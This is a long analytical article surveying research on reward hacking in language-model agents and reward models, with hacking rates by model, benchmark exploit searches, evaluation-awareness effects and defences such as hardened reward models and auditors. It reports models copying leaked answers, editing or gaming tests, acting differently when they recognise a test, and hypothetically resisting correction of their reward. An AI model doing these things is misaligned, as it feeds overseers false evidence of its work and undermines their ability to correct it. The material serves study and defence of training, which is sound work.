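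A grader outside the agent's workspace recomputes the right answer. Separately, fixed rules search the agent's logs for six kinds of hack, such as reading leaked answers or editing the scoring code, so a run can be counted as both correct and a hack. In one run, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain records in a 50 MB log, which takes about eight commands to do honestly. It instead found a file containing the answers and copied them, using only two commands.

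The rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Thaman checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three false alarms and no missed hacks, although the rules could miss an unfamiliar kind of hack.

The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and R1-Zero, which share an architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek trained V3 mainly on example responses, and R1-Zero with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 hacked 0.6% of the time and R1-Zero 13.9%, a difference of 13.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.9 to 17.4). The rates by task family are less reliable. Thaman lists 0.4% to 0.8% for V3 in each family, but describes so few runs per family that a single hack would give a rate above 1%.

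This comparison rules out architecture and pretraining as the cause, but it can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because everything after pretraining differed. The example responses may have made V3 more honest, rather than reinforcement learning making R1-Zero less honest. Thaman calls the comparison observational. At OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the models that relied more on reinforcement learning for reasoning also hacked more, but they also differ from the others in ability and training data. The two Claude models with rates of 0% were trained with reinforcement learning too, as part of a broader process. Thaman also didn't vary the amount of reinforcement learning, so the result provides little direct evidence about mild training.

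One model's hacking rate can be a poor measure of how exploitable the tasks are. Both DeepSeek models worked in the same environment with the same exploits available, but testing only V3 would have shown almost no hacking.

The hacking rate also depends on how much honest work a task takes. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks, with more data, tighter limits and extra checks but the same exploits. Successful honest runs took a median of 23 tool calls on the harder versions, compared with 12 on the standard ones.

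| Model | Standard tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.6% | 3.9% |
| o3 | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 13.9% | 22.3% |

The rises from zero are too small to be significant on their own, but the rate went up for all 13 models. Hacking also became more common when Thaman linked tasks into longer chains, with a sharp rise at five steps. Thaman's explanation is that the fifth step is the first whose result the agent can't check for itself. Each model attempted only five chains of each length, so the evidence that the sharp rise comes at exactly five steps is weak.

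Thaman then hardened the environment by randomizing intermediate results, verifying each step, protecting the scoring files and limiting which files the agent could read. The average hacking rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, a relative drop of 87.7%, while task success barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Both hacking rates come from models that were not prompted to hack. The drop shows that the models mostly stopped using the old exploits, but a search aimed at the hardened version might find new ones.

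### When someone goes looking

In *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested patched benchmarks with that kind of search. Their system, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to read a benchmark's code, list its flaws and build an exploit. The agent may read everything during the search, but the exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. BenchJack got nearly perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks.

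Another coding agent then patched the benchmarks. Almost all the original exploits stopped working, but a new BenchJack audit found that only four patches had cut the hacking rate by more than half. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. Blocking known exploits was a weak test of the patches, as blocking known attacks had been for image defenses.

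A narrower search found exploits for far fewer Terminal-Bench tasks than BenchJack did. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, told three leading models to pass tasks without solving them, but did not show them the verifier's code. The models hacked 323 of 1,968 tasks (16%) from five benchmarks. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, they hacked 13 of 89. BenchJack also attacked 89 Terminal-Bench tasks and had a near-perfect result, but it had read the code and used a weakness that nearly all the tasks shared.

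Access to the verifier's code can matter even on a single task. On one task about fast GPU programs, Zhong and colleagues made 49 attempts without the code, and none found a particular flaw in the speed measurement. Attackers who could read the code exploited that flaw twice. Exploiting it didn't require reading the code, so a model without access might have guessed it. Zero successes in 49 independent attempts are compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%.

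The elicited rate also depends on whether the model follows instructions to hack. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) published the runs from a closely related audit, which confirmed 331 hackable tasks. The percentages below are calculated from their counts for the final round, in which every model was instructed to hack.

| Model | Runs | Hacked | Solved honestly | Earned no reward |
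|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2,462 | 45% | 42% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,163 | 69% | 2% | 29% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1,664 | 61% | 9% | 30% |

Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task honestly in 42% of these runs, whether because it declined to hack or because honest work was easier. An auditor who used only that model would have had fewer real attempts to find exploits. The dataset also doesn't provide an unprompted hacking rate for comparison, because its runs without the instruction to hack include only honest successes (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026, *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*).

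A stronger attacker finds more exploits in the same tests. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had models write wrong fixes for 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks and ran each fix against the task's tests. If a fix passed, a separate program compared its behaviour with that of the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 found exploits on 22.4% of the tasks, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 on an average of 57.8% over three runs. Each of the three runs found exploits on 28 or 29 tasks, and together they found exploits on 35.

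These attackers had seen part of the reference fix, which a model in training would not see. Without that excerpt, Sonnet 5.5's figure fell to 32.0%. A fix can also behave differently from the reference and still be valid. If only fixes that differed on a case described in the bug report are counted, the rates were 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5 with the reference excerpt.

Searches for exploits can also produce false alarms. When Sonnet 5.5 had not seen the reference, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the correct fix. Counting every passing attempt as a hack would have overstated the number of hacks.

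An attack can also miss a flaw that a simpler check finds. Rajan had an agent attack 61 scientific tasks, and it passed none of them by cheating. In a separate test of 40 such tasks, a script corrupted correct outputs in known ways and submitted them to the verifiers. Five verifiers accepted outputs that were clearly wrong. The agent had attacked four of those five tasks without success.

### Ordinary runs on the same benchmarks

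For a few benchmarks, Rajan also examined runs in which nobody had asked the model to cheat. A second model judged whether the passing results from those runs were wrong. The table lists these findings alongside those from the deliberate searches, including the one by Zhong and colleagues on Terminal-Bench.

| Benchmark | Tasks on which a search found an exploit | Ordinary passing runs judged wrong |
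|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 13 of 89 (15%) | 4 of 142 (2.8%) |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 9 of 112 (8.0%) | 12 of 1,344 (0.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | 2 to 4 of 16 (13–25%) | 26 of 485 (5.4%) |

The search gives the higher figure in each row, but dividing one column by the other would be a mistake because the middle column counts tasks and the last counts passing runs. A strong model that solves most tasks honestly will have a low share of wrong passes even if every task has an exploit. The Terminal-Bench runs came from 22 tasks, most of them chosen because their tests looked lax, and the R2E-Gym figure excludes code identical to the reference fix.

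Many of the wrong passes were probably incomplete fixes that the tests failed to catch, with no attempt to cheat. Training would still reward these fixes.

Rajan also checked whether models do better on hackable tasks. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, models passed the tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack 28.6 percentage points more often than other tasks of the same difficulty. But easy tasks are easier both to solve and to hack, and most of the gap disappeared once Rajan accounted for whether Sonnet 5.5 could pass the task at all, so most of it is not evidence of hacking.

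Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, compared ordinary runs in a standard test environment with runs in a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 91.2% of tasks in the standard environment and 82.0% in the strict one. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap of any model tested on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark. Cursor says that Composer's standard score mixed coding ability with access to known fixes. The gap isn't a hacking rate, because a model that looked up a fix it could have written anyway would pass in both environments.

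### The rates developers publish

In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos Preview. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card, gives hacking rates on tasks that can't be solved honestly, with and without an instruction not to hack. Anthropic has since published cards for newer models.

| Impossible tasks | Instruction | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.6 |
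|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | No warning | 37.5% | 45.0% |
| Coding | Told not to hack | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| Using a computer's screen | Neutral | 13.3% | 24.0% |
| Using a computer's screen | Told not to hack | 3.8% | 31.6% |

Telling Mythos Preview not to hack nearly halved its hacking rate on coding, but Opus 4.6 hacked more often on the screen tasks when told not to. A published rate therefore describes a model together with its instructions. Published figures can also contain mistakes. Anthropic (2025) corrected the impossible-task results in its Claude Opus 4 card more than three months after releasing the card.

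Adding one sentence can change the observed hacking rate, even if it doesn't mention hacking. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested Claude models in an environment with a deliberately tempting shortcut. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a sentence identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell from 57% to 53%.

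Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated in most of peralice's other artificial environments, but it exploited a weak scorer on a real Terminal-Bench task. peralice did this work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, but it suggests that a near-zero rate of cheating on artificial traps may not carry over to ordinary flawed tasks.

In Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, 43% of audit transcripts showed signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the system card gives little or no indication of how this changed the model's behaviour. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the model would hack more or less often in real use.

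A finished model's hacking rate doesn't show how hacking changed during training. In the earlier experiments with process reward models, hacking sometimes appeared only after hundreds of steps, so a developer would need rates from several points in training to see whether hacking was still increasing when the run ended.

### Why the figures can't be pooled

Published hacking rates for OpenAI's o3 and models of its generation vary widely. Thaman measured 11.8% for o3 on standard tasks. According to Zhong and colleagues, the evaluation group METR found hacking in 30.4% of o3's runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. R&D World, a trade publication, reports that METR's rates for models of that generation reached 100% on certain RE-Bench tasks where the model could see the scoring function. An average of these figures would mostly reflect which tasks were included.

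The number of attempts can create a large difference by itself. Suppose that an agent hacks a task in 1% of runs. If an audit makes 50 independent attempts and calls the task hackable after one success, the chance of that label is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

Across many such tasks, with the same agent and tests, 1% of runs would involve hacking and 39% of tasks would count as "hackable".

The standard of proof affects the measured rate as much. Of the 1,344 passing DeepSWE results that Rajan examined, 542 (40%) differed from the reference on something the instructions required. Two model reviewers both judged 47 of these wrong (3.5% of all passing results), and a stricter review confirmed 12 (0.9%). Rajan also cites a separate audit, TestJack, which used different models and a different rule and rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs.

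*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) detects only the exploits its developers planted, so its rates omit any others an agent finds. In their survey *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) decline to combine results from incompatible tests, and treat METR's cases as examples of hacking, not as estimates of how common it is. The useful comparisons change one thing at a time, as when Thaman hardened an environment or Rajan replaced the attacker.

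### When the unprompted rate is the one that matters

Someone deploying a model could argue that its elicited hacking rate doesn't matter, because customers won't ask it to look for exploits and an exploit it never uses does no harm. This is a good argument for a fixed model whose real tasks and instructions resemble those used to measure its observed rate. If a model hacks only when told to, an elicited rate of 60% would greatly overstate the risk.

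Even then, the developer needs enough runs. Thaman saw no hacks from Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the standard tasks, but the confidence interval extends to 1.3%. If the true rate were that high, the model would hack about 13,000 times in a million similar tasks. Harder tasks could raise the rate further, as they did in Thaman's tests.

The argument is much weaker for a developer who wants to use the same tests as a training reward, because training changes the model and reinforces whatever passes. Rajan examined data used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B, a coding model, where every example had passed its task's tests. Of 873 examples whose code differed from the reference fix, one model reviewer judged 60 (6.9%) to be wrong fixes. One of these recognized the tests' random numbers and returned answers from a stored table. The agents that wrote these examples did not need to be told to hack, and because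 the wrong fixes passed the tests, they entered the next model's training data as successes.

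## Where the comparison between attacks and training may fail

Nobody was looking for the wrong fixes that ended up in SWE-agent-LM-32B's training data, whereas an attacker searches for failures deliberately. Several objections to treating a training run as a weak attack rest on this difference, and some of them limit what targeted searches can show.

### Training does not aim at failure

An attack on an image classifier is designed to cause wrong labels, whereas training is designed to increase reward, which a model can also get by doing good work. An ordinary training run may therefore never produce the gibberish that outscored GPT-5's answers, in which case the gibberish does no harm.

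The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists a similar problem among its open research questions. A tester who uses a very unusual input to make a model misbehave may have just jailbroken it, and so learned little about how it tends to behave. AISI asks how to measure when an input has become too adversarial. The same question applies to hacks that only a deliberate search would find.

One can put ordinary training and a targeted search on a single scale:

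$$R_\lambda(x,y) = r_{\text{proxy}}(x,y) - \lambda\, r_{\text{gold}}(x,y)$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the ordinary training reward, and larger values reward low quality more. Suppose the good answer and the nonsense from the earlier invented example have gold scores of 2.0 and −2.0. The good answer then gets a reward of $2 - 2\lambda$ and the nonsense gets $1.5 + 2\lambda$, so the nonsense scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.125. The search by Bukharin and colleagues used weights of 8 to 12, far from the 0 of ordinary training.

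The size of the incentive needed to produce hacking is informative. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes experiments in a simulated version of the party game Codenames. The experimenters gave the overseers known flaws and trained models with adversarial incentives of different strengths. It took a stronger incentive to produce hacking when the overseers used scalable oversight during training, a family of techniques that help a weaker judge supervise a stronger model.

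Gleave and colleagues give the main reply to this objection in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023). They distinguish the main system, which is the model in training, from the helper systems that train or check it, such as a reward model. For each training method, they ask whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether the method gives it an incentive to do so. They call their risk estimates subjective. They rate the risk as high for reinforcement learning on a learned reward model, and low to medium for imitation learning, where the model learns to match examples and is not rewarded for fooling a scorer.

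In reinforcement learning, the policy is trained to raise the scorer's output, and it can do that by exploiting the scorer even if nobody intends it to. Gleave and colleagues grant that the adversary here "might be a relatively stupid optimization process", but point out that many successful attacks are much simpler than the networks they break. For example, the adversary that learned to beat KataGo started from random weights.

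This reply works only for hacks that outscore the best honest work, which the nonsense in the example does not.

The objection also assumes that the policy rarely writes hacks, but training can make them more common. *Steering RL Training* sets out to study hacks that models learn during training and that are extremely rare or undetectable in the starting model. A policy that can reason about its task doesn't have to find a hack by chance. If an agent reads a test file and notices that it checks only three lists, it can work out how to cheat before it has ever done so. A hack that a simple policy would write once in a million attempts could then appear in the agent's first few.

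### Fresh labels during training

Most of the targeted searches attacked a reward model that stayed fixed. Developers who train on human feedback can instead keep collecting labels as the policy changes, which is called online training. Some researchers argue that this makes the process tolerant of a flawed reward model:

1. The policy trains against the current reward model and starts to exploit a flaw.
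2. Some of the exploiting responses turn up among those that people are asked to compare.
3. People prefer other responses, and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments.
4. The exploit stops paying, and the policy can safely train a little longer.

On this view, the reward model only has to be right about the kinds of responses that the current policy writes. The KL penalty keeps the policy from moving too far between rounds of labelling. Training with a fragile reward model therefore takes more labels, but it still works. Poor robustness is then just poor sample efficiency, meaning that the system learns less from each label. Supporters of this view add that sample efficiency has so far improved with larger models, and that companies have commercial reasons to keep improving it.

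Researchers on the other side accept much of this. If the labelling fell behind, they say, the policy would probably jump from one exploit to the next and end up useless, which is not especially dangerous. Their worry is how many labels the process might need. Suppose a response can combine any of 20 separate tricks. There are

$$2^{20} \approx 1{,}050{,}000$$

possible combinations. If each correction teaches the reward model about a single trick, 20 corrections may be enough. If each teaches it about only one exact combination, people would need to make about a million, and the developer might as well drop the reward model and have people score the policy directly.

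Adversarial training gives some indication of which case is more realistic. It involves deliberately finding failures, labelling them and retraining, which fresh labels do incidentally. It has made models harder to attack but not safe from new attacks, and there is no obvious reason why the incidental version should work better. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024) found that larger models were clearly more robust after adversarial training, while models trained only on ordinary data gained little from size. Larger models may therefore learn more from each labelled exploit, but size does little for robustness if nobody labels any.

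Gleave and colleagues also pointed out in 2023 that developers had often trained reward models online or in repeated rounds, and that these models still gave high scores to gibberish. Developers needed a KL penalty as well. This fits the fault-tolerant view, which relies on the penalty, but a low hacking rate in such a run may be due as much to the penalty as to the labels.

The timing of labels matters as well as their number. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, hacking took over within 320 responses, so a team that collected new labels after every 10,000 responses would have missed the whole rise. Most exploits spread more slowly.

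The two sides also have an unresolved disagreement about future training. If a language model has already learned a skill from its training data, a modest number of labels can bring it out. The worried side expects developers to want skills beyond those of the people who wrote the data. Teaching these would take many more training steps, and fresh human labels for all of them could be too expensive, so developers would rely on the reward model for longer. One answer is that predicting many writers well probably requires more ability than any one of them has, in which case bringing out existing skills could be enough even for superhuman performance.

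People also disagree about whether a brief period of hacking has lasting effects. It may do little harm, because later labels remove the reward for it. But training might strengthen something in the model that works against its developers, and later corrections might teach the model to avoid detection. One proposal is that whenever people find a hack, they fix the reward model, return the policy to an earlier checkpoint, and train again from there, so that the final policy has never been rewarded for that hack. This would take more labels, and the number of extra labels would measure how fragile the reward model is.

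If fresh labels do make training fault-tolerant, a low hacking rate reflects both the reward model and the people correcting it. A developer who then uses the final reward model to train another policy without new labels removes one of the protections that kept the rate low. The argument is also less reassuring for automatic tests, because a test suite doesn't improve during training unless someone reads the programs that pass and rewrites the tests.

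### Learned values and the reward that taught them

Some alignment researchers reject the idea that an AI system's goals have to withstand adversarial search. In their example, a mother wants her son to work hard at school. She could raise a boy who cares about working hard, or one who cares only about how she would rate his plans. The second boy has a reason to look for plans that she would overrate, and as he gets cleverer he will find some, such as spending time near a gym teacher she has a crush on. The first boy has no reason to look for such plans, and he would want to avoid any plan that tricked him into thinking he was working hard, because it would lead to less hard work.

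According to this argument, an agent uses its values to guide its search for plans and doesn't look for plans that exploit errors in those values, so the values can be imprecise without disaster. For example, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well. An agent that searched every possible plan for the one with the highest rating would be in much more danger, because it would tend to pick a plan whose rating was badly wrong. But real agents consider only a few plans, and can choose which kinds of plan to think about.

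Critics have several answers. One is that the mismatch between the developer and the system remains, but lies in their concepts. If a developer wants an AI that makes diamonds, the AI may learn a concept of "diamond" that includes some imitations. It would then fill a warehouse with imitations that it classifies as diamonds, and the developer would see this as an exploit.

Another answer is that humans have values of their own and consider few plans, yet still fall for scams and talk themselves into destructive ideologies. An AI that did as much thinking as a whole society might come across many more such ideas. Critics also doubt that developers can give up hard search, since a system that searches for high-scoring plans might outcompete one that doesn't. Defenders of the argument reply that a hard search wastes effort, because the agent has to protect its own judgment against the plans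 it is generating. They accept that an agent with good values can make mistakes, but think mistakes are much less likely when the agent isn't looking for them.

The argument is about what a finished agent pursues, and its supporters say it is not about using a scorer in training. They themselves suggest producing an agent that values diamonds by rewarding a model when it collects them. That reward has to be right in the situations the model actually encounters. If the developers sometimes reward it for collecting an imitation diamond by mistake, the agent may learn to value imitations too.

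On this argument, the reward model has to be accurate only on the responses the policy produces in training, which is a much weaker requirement than accuracy on every possible text. Say that a training run produces 100,000 responses, and the reward model badly overrates 50 of them. It would also overrate countless texts that the policy never wrote, but if the aim is to teach good values, only the 50 matter. A low hacking rate is then more useful than the comparison with weak attacks suggests, because it measures how often the training reward was wrong where it could affect the policy. The measured rate still has to match the true rate, and even a few rewarded hacks might teach the policy the wrong lesson.

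Training might instead produce an agent that, like the second boy, pursues the score itself. Suppose people's judgments are perfect but too expensive to use at every step, so developers train a reward model to imitate them. The reward model makes mistakes on unfamiliar outcomes, and an agent that can plan may work out how to reach such an outcome without having tried it. Developers would then get new labels only after the agent had acted, which is too late if the result can't be undone. The agent might even try to stop them from correcting the reward model, since a correction would lower its future score.

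With an agent like this, flaws that never came up in training could be dangerous. Developers could not tell from a low hacking rate which kind of agent they had trained, because both kinds would behave in much the same way until this one became able to find an exploit and saw a chance to use it.

### Deciding what counts as a hack

An image altered within the usual limits keeps its correct label, so a program can check the classifier's answer. Reward hacking often can't be checked this way, because someone has to judge whether a response earned credit it didn't deserve, and that judgment can be wrong.

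Researchers also use the term "reward hacking" for different failures, which causes confusion. Some use it mainly for cases where a policy fools the people who judge it, and call a reward model's failure to predict those people's judgments poor sample efficiency. Others use it for the reward model's failure but not for the people's. Gleave and colleagues mention a training run in which the policy fooled people by appearing to grasp an object without doing so. Comparing the reward model with the human labels would have shown no disagreement, because both were wrong.

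This also affects how researchers measure a reward model's robustness. Bukharin and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the only known reliable method was to train a policy and see how long it took before reward hacking occurred. They added that human evaluation is expensive and that people can easily miss small misalignments. A reward model could therefore seem robust even if hacking began early, because nobody noticed it.

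*best of n with misaligned reward models for math reasoning* describes an experiment with a reward model that copied the judgment of a weaker language model but slightly favoured worse reasoning. Picking the highest-scoring of several solutions could reduce the share with correct reasoning, while the solutions looked no worse to the weaker model. A judge's approval can therefore hold steady while quality falls, though the post warns that best-of-n doesn't capture the dynamics of real training, and that real reward models are rarely adversarial in this way.

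A calculation shows how large the effect on a measured hacking rate can be. Let $h$ be the true rate, $s$ the share of hacks that the judge catches, and $f$ the share of honest responses that the judge wrongly flags. The measured rate is

$$\hat{h} = s\,h + f\,(1 - h)$$

The numbers below are invented, with $f$ at 1% throughout.

| True hacking rate | Share of hacks the judge catches | Measured hacking rate |
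|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 1.0% |
| 2% | 50% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 10% | 1.9% |

The last two rows look almost the same to a developer, although one policy hacks five times as often as the other. Training can move a policy towards the last row if the judge has the same blind spots as the reward model, because hacks that both overrate keep earning reward and are never counted. A larger sample would make the measured rate more precise, but it would still leave out the hacks that the judge misses.

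The first row shows an error in the other direction, because a judge who wrongly flags honest work as hacking can push the measured rate above the true one. The measured rate is therefore a lower bound on exploitability only if someone has confirmed the hacks.

Using the judge to decide when training is finished makes matters worse. Gleave and colleagues note that a lab is unlikely to throw away an expensive model after one failed check. It will probably adjust the training and try again, which puts some optimization pressure on the check itself. Suppose every version of a model hacks, and the check misses this 5% of the time. If the lab makes ten independent attempts and stops at the first that passes, the chance that a hacking model gets through is

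$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

However, a clear right answer doesn't guarantee a good test. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defense published at a leading computer-security conference. Following the gradient in the direction that should have increased the loss made the model more accurate. Carlini reversed the attack's direction by changing one character in the code, and accuracy fell to 5%, compared with 92% on unaltered images. Carlini worries that defenses this weak still get published even though researchers know more about testing image classifiers than about any other problem in adversarial machine learning.

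The objection is therefore right that the two fields differ, but that is no reason to trust low hacking rates more. A test for reward hacking can fail because the search was weak, as happened in image tests, but it can also fail because the judge was wrong.

Researchers can avoid part of the judging problem by designing tasks where the hack is unmistakable. *Steering RL Training* recommends always rewarding the correct answer, so that a model never has to answer wrongly to earn the reward. It criticizes earlier set-ups that hinted at a wrong answer or supplied incorrect tests, because a model that went along with them might only have been confused about its instructions. With a task designed this way, a program can count the hacks, but the count covers only the loophole that the researchers built, which may be easier to recognize than the loopholes in a real reward.

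### Which claims survive

The objections affect some claims much more than others. The table covers the claims that a scorer has hacks, that a particular run hacked little, and that a stronger optimizer would hack the same scorer.

| Objection | The scorer has hacks | This run hacked little | A stronger optimizer would hack it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training does not aim at failure | Stands | Stands | Needs a reachable hack that outscores honest work |
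| Fresh labels fix the reward model | Stands for the version tested | Stands, for the reward model and labellers together | Weaker for as long as the labels keep up |
| Values need not be robust | Stands | Stands, and matters more | Depends partly on whether the agent pursues the score |
| The judge can be wrong | Stands once someone confirms a hack | Doubtful without a reliable judge | Harder to check as the policy improves |

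A claim about the scorer is the easiest to defend, because it needs only one confirmed example. People can examine that example closely, and it doesn't matter that the search that found it was nothing like training. But to estimate how common such hacks are, researchers need a reliable way to judge many responses.

A training run can produce little hacking even when a targeted search successfully exploits the same reward model. The run's own rate of hacking better describes the policy it produced. But establishing that this rate is low requires a judge who is accurate across many ordinary responses, including any that the policy has learned to make convincing.

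Predictions about a stronger optimizer need the most evidence, because the hack has to outscore honest work and the policy has to be able to find it. The nonsense found by Bukharin and colleagues may fail the first condition, and the gibberish that outscored GPT-5 may fail the second. The empty sentence that earned full marks from Qwen-7B met both. If a mild run finds no hack, a stronger run might still find one that meets both conditions, and none of the four objections rules that out.

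## Hardening reward models and testing them so that a low hacking rate is informative

A developer worried about hacks that a stronger run might find can retrain the reward model on known hacks. The developer can also test the search by measuring how often it finds a flaw known to be in the model.

### Retraining on known hacks

Bukharin and colleagues turned the responses from their targeted search into training data. In each new preference pair, the rejected answer was an adversarial response and the chosen answer was an ordinary response from the starting model that the target reward model scored above average. They kept an adversarial response only if the target scored it above the starting model's average and the two reward models disagreed about it far more than usual. Nearly all of these responses really were bad, so nobody had to label them.

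They added about 1,000 pairs to the original data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and attacked the new model. After two rounds the attack no longer worked, and they stopped.

They also trained ordinary policies against the hardened reward models. With real preference data, the policy kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as with a conventional reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, hardening raised the best gold reward only slightly, but the policy mostly kept its gains as training went on. Accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, so the benchmark barely reflected the change. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training.

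Adding many more pairs made the final policy worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversarial responses were too similar to each other, so the reward model overfitted to them.

### What a failed attack proves

Bukharin and colleagues hardened the reward model with data from one attack and stopped when that same attack failed, after two rounds. The failure was therefore their stopping condition and not an independent test. It shows that two rounds removed most of the flaws this attack can find. The attack misses flaws that both reward models share, so there is no reason to expect retraining to remove them.

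The longer training runs are better evidence, because ordinary training had no part in the hardening.

Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their hardened models against standard attacks. Tamber's group trained reward models to resist one kind of edit and then attacked them with several. The table shows how often each attack made a rejected answer outscore the chosen one.

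| Reward model trained to resist | Typos and word edits | Token swaps guided by gradients | Plausible word swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93.3% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0% | 88.0% | 96.0% |
| Token swaps guided by gradients | 73.7% | 68.3% | 97.0% |
| A combination of four methods | 62.7% | 64.7% | 97.0% |

A developer who trained on gradient-guided swaps and tested only with those would report an improvement of 27 percentage points. The improvement against plausible word swaps was 2.3 points, though the training did slow that attack, raising the average number of steps from 49 to 76. The combined method also helped in ordinary reinforcement learning. In one comparison, a judge model rated the policy trained with the hardened reward model better 46.3% of the time and the other policy better 42.6% of the time.

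Hardening might also fail to stop attacks that scramble the policy's vocabulary, like the one whose gibberish outscored GPT-5. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) notes that the attacker built by Bukharin and colleagues writes only ordinary language, so a reward model that resists that attacker may still fail against gibberish.

### A hacker and an auditor

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, left the reward model unchanged and added a classifier to watch for hacks. In the first stage, a policy (the hacker) learns to get high scores without alerting the classifier (the auditor). The hacker receives two numbers for each response, the reward model's score $R$ and the auditor's estimate $A$ of the probability that the response is genuine. Its reward is

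$$R + 0.5 \log A$$

with a KL penalty to keep its text plausible.

The auditor doesn't read the text. It receives the reward model's internal activations, taken just before the final score. For genuine examples it uses responses that people preferred, and for exploits it uses suspicious responses from the hacker. Beigi and colleagues measure suspicion as

$$S = (1 - C)\,G$$

where $G$ is how far the hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. $C$ measures whether the hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction, in activation space, as the preferred response does. Suppose that the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 3, so that $G = 1$. If $C$ is 0.9, the hacker's response looks like a better version of the preferred one, and $S$ is only 0.1. If $C$ is 0.2, the score rose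 for some other reason, and $S$ is 0.8.

The hacker and auditor take turns training, so each adapts to the other. The auditor also keeps training on up to 1,000 hacks that it previously missed.

In the second stage, Beigi and colleagues freeze the auditor and train an ordinary policy on the reward $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set to 2 or 3. They compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits that had similarly high scores, averaging 0.91 and 0.89. The auditor's average estimates were 0.89 and 0.21. With $\gamma = 2$, responses with these average values would earn

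$$0.91 \times 0.89^2 \approx 0.72 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.89 \times 0.21^2 \approx 0.04$$

They tested the method on flattery, on needlessly long answers and on code, where a policy could game the visible tests by storing the expected outputs. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Training method | Flattering answers | Average length in tokens | Gaming of code tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
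| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Average of several reward models | 49.8% | 219 | 40.6% |
| Reward model retrained by the method of Bukharin and colleagues | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

The auditor did best in every column, and the share of programs that passed hidden tests rose from 37.1% to 38.4%. The fourth row is the closest to an outside test of the retraining method. Retraining reduced hacking, but a model in an ordinary training run still learned to game the code tests more than a third of the time. This doesn't contradict the two-round result, because the tasks and reward models differed from those in the original experiments.

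The hacker adapted to the auditor only while the auditor could adapt too. Beigi and colleagues argue that the frozen auditor can handle ordinary training because it has already faced a stronger opponent. That is plausible, but they don't report training a new hacker against the frozen auditor. The hardened versions of KataGo failed that kind of test.

The policy in the second stage gains by fooling the auditor, but it searches for exploits less effectively than the hacker. When Beigi and colleagues trained a hacker on $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, its yield of verified exploits was 0.44, compared with 0.71 for the reward with the logarithm. Good answers also score well under $R \cdot A^{\gamma}$, so the hacker drifted towards giving those instead of exploits.

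The auditor also does poorly on unfamiliar hacks. When it was trained on code gaming and tested on other kinds of hacks, or the reverse, it ranked a genuine response above an exploit only 55% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Reward model ensembles

An older defense is to train several reward models and use their average score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. According to Bukharin and colleagues, several teams have found that ensembles slow reward hacking but do not prevent it.

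Averaging reward models reduces only the errors that differ between them. Suppose four reward models each make independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, and all four overrate flattery by 2 points. Averaging their scores cuts the standard deviation to 0.5, but the average still overrates flattery by 2 points.

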